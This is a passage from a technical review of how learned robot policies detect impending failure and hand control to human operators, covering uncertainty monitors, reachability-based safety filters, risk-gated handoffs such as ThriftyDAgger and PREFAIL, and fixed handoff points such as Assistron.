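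*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, which runs two detectors side by side because robots fail in two different ways. The first looks for erratic behaviour, such as jittering between two plans. Each time the policy replans, this detector draws a batch of action chunks, measures how far the batch has moved from the previous one over the time steps they share, and adds the result to a running total called STAC. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which describes the method again, treats the link between large shifts and later failure as a hypothesis. The second detector looks for robots that steadily do the wrong thing. It gives a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images and text, the video so far, the task and the time left, and the VLM answers whether the robot is failing.

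In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC caught 99% of erratic failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. In ten successful and ten failed runs of a real chair-pushing task, STAC caught eight failures and the vision-language model (VLM) caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. The VLM took 14 seconds on average to answer, which would be far too slow to stop a cup from slipping. Agia and colleagues accept the delay because a stalled robot can usually wait.

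Römer and colleagues found a weakness in the running total. Failed rollouts tend to continue until time runs out, so their totals keep growing, and the monitor can end up detecting failures by their length. In the paper's comparison, running totals raised accuracy but delayed the alarm considerably. A score over only the last few moments gave earlier warnings but more false alarms.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor designed to keep up with a large VLA. It compares the single chunk of actions the policy has already produced with the previous one, and scales the mismatch by the arm's speed, since a centimetre matters more in a slow, careful movement. It also measures how far the last layer's activations lie from those in the training data, and raises an alarm if either score is too high. The monitor needs no failed rollouts and added one to three milliseconds,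 or about 1–2%, to each prediction.

The tests of the combined monitor used two vision-language-action models (VLAs), six real tasks and a large simulated benchmark. The main measure combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. A score of 1 means that, at some threshold, the monitor catches every failure and raises no false alarms. In simulation the combined monitor scored 0.94 with one VLA and 0.72 with the other, while STAC scored 1.00 with the first and only 0.45 with the second. The combined monitor's advantage is therefore that its performance varied less between the two VLAs. Combining signals can also lower the score: on a kitchen task the chunk comparison alone scored 0.99, and adding the weaker activation score reduced the result to 0.74.

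Most of these monitors are built for one task or one fine-tuned policy. *SAFE* aims for a monitor that works on new tasks, so it trains a classifier on successes and failures from some tasks and tests it on others. Across four simulated combinations of VLA and benchmark, AUROC averaged about 0.81 on the training tasks and 0.78 on new ones. An AUROC of 0.78 means that when a successful rollout is paired with a failed one, the successful one gets the higher failure score about one time in five. The best alternative on new tasks, which measured distance to stored activations from past successes and failures, reached 0.74. The classifier also did best on a real arm, in tests on 13 tasks with 30 successes and 30 failures each.

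### Asking a question or asking for a takeover

A robot can be unsure because the instruction is vague or because the robot lacks the skill to follow it, and these problems call for different help. If the user says "put the cup in the rack" and there are two racks, the robot only needs to ask which one, and nobody has to take control of the arm.

KnowNo, a 2023 system by Ren and colleagues, handled vague instructions. A language model proposed several next steps, conformal prediction narrowed them to a set that probably contained the right one, and the robot asked a person if more than one step remained. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy point out that KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out whatever step it chose. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, drops that assumption.

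The method starts with ten possible action sequences from the policy. A world model, which is a network that predicts future camera images, works out where each would lead, and a VLM describes each outcome in words. The VLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which outcome fits the instruction, and "none of the above" is always one of the choices. Conformal prediction keeps every choice whose probability is above a calibrated cut-off, and the robot acts on what remains:

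- If one action remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several choices remain, the robot asks the user what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, the policy can't do the task, so a person takes over and the corrections train a small add-on to the policy.

In one test, the instruction was to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". When asked directly, the VLM confidently picked the right-hand hole if all the samples went there, ignoring the possibility that the user was left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have it first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each meaning, and then judge the outcomes under each one. This made the probabilities reflect the uncertainty more accurately, even before any calibration.

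Calibration used 80 pairs of scenes and instructions and aimed to include the right choices 85% of the time. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over the same kind of steering without calibration. It also saved human effort. On a real cup-sorting task, people were in control for 6% of the time, against 10% when they stepped in on their own judgement and 16% when disagreement between several copies of the policy triggered the call. For inserting a block, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The figures for people stepping in on their own judgement leave out the time they spent watching, so the true saving over that method is larger.

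The check happens only two or three times per task, before each main phase, so it doesn't help if a cup slips between checks. The 85% figure is also based on the assumption that the VLM describes the imagined outcomes accurately.

### Why asking in unfamiliar states makes sense in theory

The theoretical argument for asking concerns mistakes that cannot be undone. Most learning algorithms with formal guarantees work by trying everything, which is unsafe when an action could cause permanent damage, such as breaking a glass. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns in one state to similar states. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, both the reward lost through worse choices and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of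 steps. If the number of questions grew with the square root of the number of steps, for instance, a learner that asked 100 times in its first 10,000 steps would ask 1,000 times in its first million. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes a related argument that a learner with a reliable mentor can bring the total chance of a catastrophe towards zero.

The learner can apply what it learns in one state to similar states, so the states worth asking about are those unlike any it has asked about before. This is a good reason to give a robot an alarm that goes off in unfamiliar states.

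The proof differs from the cup example in some obvious ways. The proof assumes the mentor answers before the learner has to act, but an operator takes seconds to respond, and the cup keeps turning in the gripper during that time. The learner also needs a measure of similarity that reflects the differences that matter, and a robot that compares camera features might treat a full glass as very similar to an empty one. Finally, a robot learns nothing from a handoff until someone retrains it, so a fixed policy will keep asking about the same thing.

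### Sure and wrong

The main objection to robot gating is that a policy can be wrong without being unsure, which Cai and colleagues also raised against uncertainty alarms. Faced with the full rack, the policy may produce the same movement towards the usual slot every time, with low entropy and no disagreement between chunks. An unfamiliarity score may stay low too, because a full rack can look much like a half-full one.

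Tests show that a robot can fail without appearing unsure. When Agia and colleagues changed the conditions so that policies mostly failed in a consistent way, STAC caught only 44% of the failures. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. In *RESETTLE*'s failed rollouts, too, all the proposed movements agreed.

Alarms for unfamiliar scenes can interrupt a robot that would have succeeded, because a strange scene isn't necessarily a dangerous one. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box in the box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts. Three monitors that compared camera features with those from past successes flagged every one of those successful rollouts, while STAC flagged 7% of them. *SAFE* objects to unfamiliarity alarms for the same reason, since a general-purpose VLA will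 meet new tasks all the time and can often do them. Thrifty-DAgger and *PREFAIL* partly avoid the problem by estimating risk or the last safe moment to stop.

One reply is to train a classifier on failures, so that it can learn what confident mistakes look like in the VLA's activations. In several of the failures that the *SAFE* classifier caught, the arm missed its grasp and went on to "place" an object it wasn't holding, moving just as it normally would with an object in its gripper. But the classifier can use only the information in those activations, and *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) notes that classifiers of this kind lose accuracy with clutter, new lighting, new objects or reworded instructions.

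Sentinel takes another approach, adding a check by a VLM that has no part in choosing the robot's movements. In the steady-failure tests, adding the VLM raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. That is a large gain, so it is important to know how well VLMs judge whether a robot is failing.

Navasardyan and colleagues tested whether 13 models could tell if a robot had succeeded at a task. They used 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, and three quarters of the failures had happened naturally. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, so it was wrong about one time in four. The five models built to detect robot failures all did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Most existing tests score a detector on data from the same source as its training data, and Navasardyan and colleagues argue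 that this makes detectors look much more reliable than they are.

The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, and badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg had gone all the way in. On precise assembly tasks, no model scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", which would cause a monitor to miss failures. Longer reasoning didn't help, and wrong answers tended to have longer reasoning. Cropping the video to the part needed to judge the outcome raised the best model's score by about two points. A majority vote of the three best models added about as much, but required running three models instead of one.

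The best model in the panel dates from 2025, so newer ones may score higher. But the models judged finished attempts from whole recordings, which is easier than a monitor's job of deciding halfway through. For the cup, the evidence at that point is a one-centimetre error in where two fingers touch the side, the kind of detail the models judged worst. A touch sensor might detect this error better than a camera. Four of the 14 sources recorded force or sound as well as video, but the models received only the pictures and the instruction.

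## The case for stopping while the task can still be saved

An uncertainty alarm does not show how long an operator has to act. A policy may waver between two ways of reaching for a cup that is standing on a table, and an operator could take an hour to respond without harm. The same policy may move the robot smoothly and consistently while the cup turns in the gripper, with two seconds left to save the task. People who defend the third position instead want the system to estimate whether anyone can still save the task, and to stop the robot or call for help before it is too late.

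### A braking distance

The calculation is easy when the physics is simple. Suppose an arm is moving towards a shelf at 0.5 m/s, and its brakes can take off 2.5 m/s of speed every second. To stop, it needs

speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.5² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.05 m

If 0.2 seconds pass between the alarm and the brakes, the arm covers another 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 m at full speed, so the alarm has to come at least 0.15 m from the shelf. At 0.14 m the arm is still in free space and nothing looks wrong on camera, but it can no longer stop before hitting the shelf.

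Two thirds of that distance comes from the delay. The remote operator from the cup timeline needs four seconds, so the arm would travel 2 m before anyone braked, which is further than many arms can reach. These distances don't depend on the policy's confidence. In this example the robot has to brake by itself, and the operator can only help afterwards.

### Which states can still be saved

Control engineers generalise this calculation with a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a version that works in time steps and gives every state a safety value V:

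V(s) = min( l(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) )

- s is the state, for example the arm's position and speed.
- l(s) is the margin, which is positive while things are fine and negative once the failure has happened. For the arm, it is the distance to the shelf.
- a is an action the robot could take now, and f(s, a) is the state that would follow one step later.

The "max" picks the action with the best future, and the "min" takes the smaller of the current margin and the best margin to come. V(s) is therefore the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. For the arm without any delay, the best action is to brake hard, so V is the distance to the shelf minus 0.05 m. At 0.12 m from the shelf, V is 0.07. At 0.04 m the margin is still positive, but V is −0.01 because even full braking would carry the arm a centimetre too far.

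V appears on both sides of the equation, so a computer solves for it iteratively. It starts with V equal to l, which is negative only at failure states. Each pass then makes V negative at any state from which every available action leads to a negative state. The negative region grows backwards from the failure states until a pass changes nothing.

The result separates the states in which the failure has happened (l below 0) from the larger set in which it has become unavoidable (V below 0). In every other state, at least one action still avoids failure. For example, a cup on the floor is in the first set, and a cup that has tipped too far for the arm to catch is in the second, even before it lands.

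Taking the "max" also assumes that whoever has control will choose the best action, which a learned policy may not do. For a handoff, it is useful to distinguish situations the policy can save by itself from those that only someone else could save. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, make this distinction for self-driving cars. They first find the states from which the existing policy will stay safe at every future moment, then the states outside that set from which a different way of driving could bring the car safely back into it. They intervene when the car enters the second region and return control when it re-enters the first. In simulations of 1,708 urban driving scenarios, this reduced safety incidents by 48%.

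Guan and Li give control to a learned correction, which acts immediately. If a person takes over instead, the takeover delay also has to be counted, as it was in the braking distance.

### Learning the boundary from camera images

For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, nobody can write down l or f. Nakamura and colleagues learned both from recordings. They trained a world model that compresses camera images into an internal state, a long list of numbers, and predicts how that state changes with each action. They labelled the images in which something had visibly fallen or spilled, and trained a classifier on these labels to replace l. Then they solved the recursion approximately with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The trials took place inside the world model's predictions, so they caused no real spills.

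They used the result as a filter on a policy. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold in that state, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out an action from a separate safety policy trained to keep V high.

In one simulated test, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one bad sequence, the classifier flagged only the last image, at step 28, when the red blocks were lying down. V turned negative at step 14, when they had just started to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the policy alone knocked a block over in 36% of rollouts, and the filter cut this to 20%. A rival method that limits the estimated chance of failure reduced it to 28%, or to 22% with a stricter setting, but with that setting the robot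 left the task unfinished 70% of the time.

On a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recordings of a robot handling an open bag of Skittles, 150 of them demonstrations that spilled. They tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy that lifted the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 rollouts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. With a good policy, a single sweet fell out over the 15 rollouts, with or without the filter.

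When a person teleoperated the robot, the same filter overrode a sharp upward pull on the closed end of the bag but allowed a lift by the open end. An operator who takes over in a hurry could make the same kind of mistake, so a filter like this may be worth leaving on after a handoff.

### Where the learned model is wrong

The filter can only prevent failures that the world model predicts. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a known unsafe movement with other bags to test how well the filter would generalise. It still worked with Skittles bags in new colours and with a black tablecloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. With the plain M&M's, it began to override the movement before the spill but still couldn't prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the vision model recognised the new bags as similar, but the part that predicts motion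 had never learned how a stiffer bag behaves.

The approach has this weakness for handling objects in general. Braking distance depends on two numbers that engineers can measure beforehand, but whether a tilted cup will slip depends on friction, contact shape and material. Shangguan and colleagues argue that a robot can't reliably identify these while it is working. Kim and colleagues count the irreversible loss of a recoverable state as a safety failure, even if nothing breaks. But they report that formal support is weak for long tasks with a lot of contact, and that rigorous control methods depend on a model of the dynamics.

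A wrong model can also make the boundary too cautious. In a driving test, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model only on cars going straight or turning left. The filter then treated any state the car could escape only by turning right as lost. If such a filter were used to call an operator, it would raise a false alarm in each of those states.

Rating an unsafe action as safe is worse than the opposite error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, where the training data never showed a simulated car entering one of two forbidden areas. When the world model predicted a drive into that area, the car jumped to a safe position in the predicted images. A value function learned from such predictions rates the drive as safe.

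Their solution is to count ignorance as failure. They train several predictors of the next internal state and measure how much they disagree, while trying to leave out disagreement that comes from ordinary randomness. They then replace the margin with

min( l(s), κ × (ε − u) )

where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold that they set by conformal prediction, and κ is a positive scaling factor. When u exceeds ε, the second term is negative, so the recursion steers away from states the model knows too little about as well as from known failures.

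Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. Over 1,000 starting positions, the policy alone failed in 41% of rollouts. The older filter cut this to 30% and the new one to 20%. Safe successes rose less, from 58% to 68% and then 72%, because the new filter left more tasks unfinished. The new filter also overrode the policy about 38% of the time, against 7% for the older one. That may be acceptable when the robot corrects itself, but if an operator had to step in that often, they might as well do the whole task themselves.

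A version that didn't separate ignorance from randomness did worse still. It failed slightly less often, in 18% of rollouts, but it succeeded safely in only 54%, less often than the policy with no filter. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar states, where a low u gives no warning. They also acknowledge that their method assumes a safe start and no unexpected disturbances.

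### Risk and a budget of human time

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that Cai and colleagues compared with AIM four years later. It has two gates, one for novelty and one for risk, and either can start a handoff.

The novelty gate uses the disagreement between several copies of the policy. Hoque and colleagues thought this insufficient, because many tasks have bottlenecks that are familiar but leave little room for error. Their examples include moving a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a crowded shelf. The risk gate covers these cases. It uses a learned estimate Q of the probability that the policy will reach the goal from its current state, discounted so that a distant success counts for less, and defines

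risk = 1 − Q

Hoque and colleagues set the thresholds according to how often the person is willing to help. If the person will respond to requests in 1% of time steps and the robot has visited 10,000 states so far, the risk threshold is the value that only 100 of those states exceeded. They set the novelty threshold the same way. In the main simulated task, novelty exceeded its threshold in 1.15% of steps and risk exceeded its threshold in 0.79%.

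Control returns to the policy when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median of all the states visited. This risk limit is much stricter than the one for starting a handoff. The gap between the two limits makes each intervention longer but stops control from switching back and forth.

The main task was to grasp a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded alone in 73 of 100 attempts, against 57 for the human-gated HG-DAgger. Removing either gate lowered its successes to 49. Some of the advantage over HG-DAgger may come from ThriftyDAgger collecting about twice as many human actions per training rollout.

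For handoffs, the more relevant test is how often a finished policy succeeds when it can call for help. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, compared with 18 when it used only the novelty gate and 12 when it used only the risk gate. The samples are small, but they suggest that the risk gate, which relies on a learned estimate of the chance of success, was the less effective of the two. Hoque and colleagues say this estimate should be trusted only near the states it was trained on.

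In a study, ten participants each looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching game between calls for help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, which required participants to watch all three robots and left them no time for the game. Participants found 33 pairs of cards with ThriftyDAgger and 21 with the next best robot-gated method.

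The robots in this study probably lost little by waiting for their turn, because holding a ring in a closed gripper for 20 steps doesn't make the task harder. ThriftyDAgger does not estimate when a person's help will stop working. Its risk score reflects the policy's own chances of success, and it stays just as high once nobody can save the task. The budget controls how many calls the person receives, regardless of how many rollouts need one.

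### Finding the last useful stop

Shangguan and colleagues measured the deadline directly by replaying each recorded fall of the box from its plate, first with an emergency stop at the halfway point. If the box stayed on the plate, they replayed the movement with a later stop, and if it fell, with an earlier one. Each replay halved the interval, and the search ended when a stop at one time step saved the box and a stop one step later didn't. For a fall at step 100, this takes about seven replays.

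They then trained a network, PREFAIL, to output a risk between 0 and 1. The target risk rises smoothly from 0.5 at the last useful stop to 1 at the fall, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. The inputs are the last five images from two cameras, the arm's position and speed, the network's recent risk estimates, and the motion of the box relative to the plate. In simulation, leaving out the relative motion lowered precision, the share of alarms that were right, from 0.995 to 0.812, and leaving out the past risk estimates lowered it to 0.314.

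The scoring is stricter than for the monitors in the previous section. An alarm in a failing run counts as correct only if it comes before the last useful stop. A later one counts as a false alarm, even though the box really does fall. Shangguan and colleagues also introduce a timeliness ratio:

η = time of the alarm / time of the last useful stop

A value of 1 means the alarm came at the last possible moment, and 0.2 means the robot stopped after a fifth of the available time.

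The researchers collected 5,775 runs in simulation and 254 on a real arm, and compared PREFAIL with ten variants of the success-only monitor by Xu and colleagues.

| Monitor | Data | Precision | Recall (failures caught) | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-only variants | simulation | 0.37–0.39 | 1.00 | 0.08–0.27 |
| PREFAIL, largest network | simulation | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Success-only variants | real arm | 0.48–0.51 | 1.00 | 0.20–0.30 |
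| PREFAIL, smallest network | real arm | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.93 |

The success-only variants caught every failure because they raised an alarm in every run, usually early on. Their recall alone would make them look perfect, but their precision is roughly the share of test runs that failed.

The comparison favors PREFAIL, though, because it trained on failures with exact labels, while the other monitors learned only from successes and were designed for slower tasks. The result is good evidence that unfamiliarity is a poor alarm for fast movements, but it doesn't show how PREFAIL would compare with a classifier that had also trained on failures.

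A high η is an advantage in a factory, where stopping early wastes time, but it would be a serious problem if an operator had to respond to the alarm before the box fell. In one real run, the box would have fallen after 0.86 seconds, so the last useful stop came earlier than that. An alarm at 93% of the available time would leave less than 0.06 seconds. PREFAIL can trigger an automatic stop that holds the box until the operator arrives.

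Shangguan and colleagues also tried slowing the arm instead of stopping it. The arm ran at full speed when the risk was 0 and slowed in proportion as the risk rose, reaching its minimum speed at 0.5. The run in which the arm would have dropped the box after 0.86 seconds finished in 1.3 seconds. It would have taken 1.2 seconds if nothing had gone wrong, and at least 1.8 seconds at a speed that was safe from the start. This is one run, but it shows how a risk estimate that rises gradually can prevent a handoff.

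### Comparing predictions with what happens

PREFAIL depends on a single, easily defined kind of failure, but in a long household task the same image can be a good sign or a bad one. A cup standing on the table is normal before the robot grasps it, a sign of a missed grasp after the arm has lifted, and a success if the instruction was to put it down. Two systems from 2026 deal with this by feeding the robot's actions into a world model.

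*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the policy's next action chunk, predicts the internal state it should lead to, and passes the sequence of predictions to a small network that outputs a failure score. The monitor needs only camera images and actions, so it can be attached to any policy. Its training labels record only whether each rollout succeeded.

The gain was clearest on the longest tasks, simulated housework that averaged more than 8,500 steps per successful rollout. Foresight reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.76, against 0.64 and 0.72 for the next best method, a version of the *SAFE* classifier. On tasks of about 250 steps, the *SAFE* classifier had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.91 against 0.89. Foresight had the highest AUROC in three of four tests on real robot arms. Zhang and colleagues reported each method at the false alarm setting that gave it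 the best balanced accuracy, so a team that had to choose the setting in advance would probably see lower figures.

In a side result, Zhang and colleagues found that a monitor trained on rollouts of π0.5, a large VLA, worked well on a smaller policy called ACT, with an AUROC of 0.94. A monitor trained on ACT and tested on π0.5 had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. As a possible explanation, they describe a task that called for picking up a toy lion and then a banana. ACT could fail after missing the lion, whereas π0.5 might pick up the banana and then go back for the lion. A monitor trained on ACT would treat the missed lion as a failure. The same state can be recoverable under one policy but not another, so a monitor of this kind may go out of date when the policy improves.

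Foresight is better at predicting whether a rollout will fail than when. During training, every step of a failed rollout is labeled "failure", including the steps before anything went wrong, although early detection gets extra weight. The AUROC uses the highest score anywhere in the rollout, so an alarm that comes too late to help counts as much as an early one.

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares a world model's predictions with what the cameras then show. Its VLA commits to chunks of up to 50 actions at ten per second, so it can go five seconds without reacting to a new image. In the paper's illustration, an object slips in the gripper at step 15, and without a monitor the policy can't respond before step 50. CheckVLA's world model predicts how the scene should change if the grip holds. The difference between this prediction and the camera images grows until the score crosses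 its threshold at step 20. The VLA needs three steps to compute a new plan, which takes over at step 23.

Liu and colleagues call an alarm timely if it comes after the trouble starts and early enough for the new plan to begin while recovery is still possible. They estimated that window in simulation by injecting disturbances and trying a set of repairs. With each monitor tuned to raise a false alarm in about 5% of successful rollouts, CheckVLA gave timely alarms for 77.9% of failures. The figure was 48.6% for a version that predicted the next images without being given the actions, and between 59% and 65% for three measures of the policy's uncertainty, taken when it committed to a chunk of actions.

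They also sorted undisturbed rollouts by whether the policy's uncertainty was high and whether the world model signalled risk.

| Policy's uncertainty | World-model risk | Share of rollouts | Failure rate | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 52% | 12% | 25% |
| high | low | 14% | 18% | 10% |
| low | high | 25% | 48% | 48% |
| high | high | 9% | 45% | 16% |

Policy uncertainty was high in 23% of the rollouts, which contained 26% of the failures, little better than choosing rollouts at random. World-model risk was high in 34% of the rollouts, which contained 65% of the failures. Nearly half of all failures came when policy uncertainty was low and world-model risk was high. Liu and colleagues classify 76% of the cases in this group as still recoverable in time, and their automatic repair rescued 31%. This is the strongest evidence for the third position because it measures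 policy uncertainty and the possibility of rescue separately on the same rollouts.

The gap between 76% and 31% shows that a timely alarm is not enough if the correction that follows is poor. CheckVLA's correction comes from the same VLA that got into trouble, and a person might do better. On a benchmark of household tasks, CheckVLA's overall success rate was 36.1%, compared with 27.6% for a robot that replanned about equally often on a fixed schedule. The better-timed alarm accounts for 3.9 points of that 8.5-point difference, and the rest comes from the way the system revises its plan and remembers earlier progress. All of these tests were in simulation, and Liu and colleagues write that changing the sensors, hardware or tasks would require new calibration and testing.

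### The cost of knowing the deadline

To learn when a rescue stops working, a system needs examples of rescues attempted at different moments. A simulator can restore the exact state before a fall as often as necessary. With a real arm, a person has to put the box back and start again, which Shangguan and colleagues describe as labour-intensive. This is one reason they have 23 times as many simulated runs as real ones. Real trials would also be harder to repeat with a full glass, which, unlike a box, would not survive being dropped seven times.

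Their search is also easier than it would be on most robots because the arm repeats a fixed movement, so each replay is nearly the same up to the stop. A learned policy reacts to new images and may behave differently each time, so there is a probability of rescue at each moment instead of a fixed deadline. Estimating that probability at seven moments in one failure, with 20 attempts at each, would take 140 rollouts and label only that failure. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured their recoverability horizons for learned policies in simulation, where rollouts mainly take computing time.

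Nakamura and colleagues avoid replays by labeling only pictures in which the failure is already visible and using the recursion to work backwards to the deadline. But their method depends on the world model, which needs recorded failures to learn from and, as the M&M's showed, may not carry over to a slightly different object.

None of these experiments measured how late a person could take over. PREFAIL used an emergency stop, CheckVLA used a new plan from the same VLA, and Nakamura and colleagues used a learned safety policy. An operator might save a cup that all three would lose, but needs seconds to get control, so the deadline for an operator could be earlier or later than the ones these systems learned. To find it, researchers would have to run the same replays with a person at the controls, who would take over each time without knowing when the alarm would come.

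## The case for fixing handoff points in advance

A system needs many recorded failures to learn when it is too late for a rescue, but designers can identify some dangerous moments before the robot ever fails. Fitting a part into a tight opening and moving through a narrow gap both take precision, letting go of an object is hard to undo, and touching a person may hurt them. Supporters of the fourth position want an operator to take control at these moments, or at least want some check, however confident the policy is.

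In the cup timeline, a remote operator needs the alarm when the only sign of trouble is a slightly off-centre grip. If the arm always stops above the cup and waits for the operator to close the gripper, the robot doesn't need a monitor to detect a bad grip. The cup stands on the table while the arm waits, so the robot is already in a hold. Handoff points just before a contact often have this advantage.

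### Finding the delicate places from how people move

Somebody has to draw up the list of delicate places, and measuring every gap in a workplace would be slow. Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, get this information from the demonstrations. People slow down when they need to be accurate. In their set-up the robot copies the demonstrator's hand in real time, so the recordings contain the slowing down. A network learns the average speed and its spread for each state, and the method computes

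precision = 1 / (average speed + standard deviation of speed)

risk = precision × policy uncertainty

The uncertainty is again the disagreement between several copies of the policy. The operator takes over when the risk crosses a threshold. Suppose demonstrators moved at 10 cm/s over the open table, with a standard deviation of 2, and at 2 cm/s beside the rack, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Precision is then 1/(10 + 2) = 1/12 over the table and 1/(2 + 0.5) = 1/2.5 at the rack, so the same disagreement between the copies counts 4.8 times as much at the rack.

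This is a compromise between a fixed list and an uncertainty alarm. Requests become rarer as the policy improves, which can't happen with a fixed list. But a robot that is sure and wrong can still fail to request help, because the calculated risk is close to zero when all the copies agree, however high the precision.

Oh and Matsubara first simulated a disc that had to pass through two gaps, 3 cm and 1.5 cm wide, without touching the walls. During training, when the expert could take over, their method succeeded in 96% of runs, compared with 73% for a method that used uncertainty alone and 78% for ThriftyDAgger, which must learn to estimate risk from failures. However, the expert was a program written to slow down near walls, so the simulation assumed the habit their method relies on.

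The tests on a real arm are more informative. Four people with robotics experience taught it to reach a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance.

| Method | Success in training, with help (shaft / ring) | Success alone after training (shaft / ring) | Handoffs (shaft / ring) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | 0% / 0% | – |
| Uncertainty alone | 41% / 40% | 43% / 55% | 16.5 / 20.3 |
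| Precision × uncertainty | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 10.5 / 16.0 |

The difference is large, even for a study with four teachers and ten test runs per policy. But Oh and Matsubara set the threshold so that about half of the training states counted as risky, which would require far more help than most operators would want to give. They also acknowledge that a demonstrator who hurries through a narrow gap would teach the system that the gap is harmless. Hand speed is less informative with a joystick, so they suggest using decision time instead.

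One simulated result is a reason for caution about using fixed handoff points for training. An expert following HG-DAgger, programmed to step in to prevent failures, produced a policy that succeeded without help only 60% of the time, compared with 100% for the precision method. Oh and Matsubara attribute this to the expert repeatedly intervening in the same area, so the corrections covered too few situations.

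### Assistron: the user steers the contacts

A general-purpose VLA may have to do tasks that nobody listed beforehand. Song, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Assistron*, therefore look for a moment that recurs in many tasks, the seconds before the gripper closes or opens. In their system, which is meant for people with motor impairments, the user speaks an instruction and π0.5 carries out the large movements without retraining. Song and colleagues argue that such a model usually picks the right object and moves towards it, then fails because it is slightly off when it makes contact.

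The system starts a handoff when two conditions hold together:

- A small network that sees the wrist camera's image puts the chance of an imminent grasp or release above 50%. It learned this from recordings in which the two seconds before each gripper change counted as positive examples.
- The VLA's next planned actions open or close the gripper. This prevents calls when the arm merely passes close to something.

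The system then blocks the VLA's gripper command and alerts the user on a screen and through the joystick. The user can also take over at any other time by moving the joystick.

A joystick gives only a few numbers, while the arm has many joints. Assistron therefore treats the user's command as a noisy measurement of the movement they want, and combines it with the movements the VLA considers likely:

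p(action | command) ∝ p(command | action) × p(action)

When the system assumes little noise, the arm follows the joystick closely, and as the assumed noise increases, the VLA's learned behavior fills in more of the movement. Once the user has finished the grasp or release, the VLA continues by itself.

In the main test, 17 novices had to restore a table to the arrangement in a picture. They opened a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and stood a pen and a tube of toothpaste in cups. Participants completed 91.3% of these subtasks with Assistron, 13.7% by giving the VLA spoken instructions only, and 96.3% with the joystick only. Assistron took 325 seconds on average and the joystick 306. With Assistron, participants were speaking or steering for 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds, roughly 40% less than with the joystick. They found Assistron less tiring than the joystick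 but trusted it less. All of them were able-bodied, and Song and colleagues say the results may not carry over to the people the system is meant to help.

So help at the contacts can rescue a policy that almost always fails alone. The study didn't test any other trigger, so it doesn't show that these moments are better than the ones an uncertainty alarm would have chosen. Some of the success came from takeovers outside the planned moments. In one run the arm opened the drawer and stayed there instead of going to fetch the grape, until the user noticed and steered it away. Song and colleagues acknowledge that help at the contacts can't reliably correct a VLA that has misunderstood the instruction.

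### Limits that ignore the task

Robots that work near people already stop at fixed limits on distance, speed or force, which involve no judgement about the task. A speed limit caps how fast the arm may move, a force limit caps how hard it may press on a person, and a separation distance is the gap at which it must begin to stop. When one of these limits or a sensor automatically stops the robot to protect someone, engineers call it a protective stop. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a red button.

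The arm from the braking example needs 0.15 m and 0.4 seconds to stop. If a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.64 m in that time, so the arm has to begin stopping when they are 0.79 m apart, plus a margin for sensor error. This distance is the same whether the arm is idle or halfway through pouring a drink.

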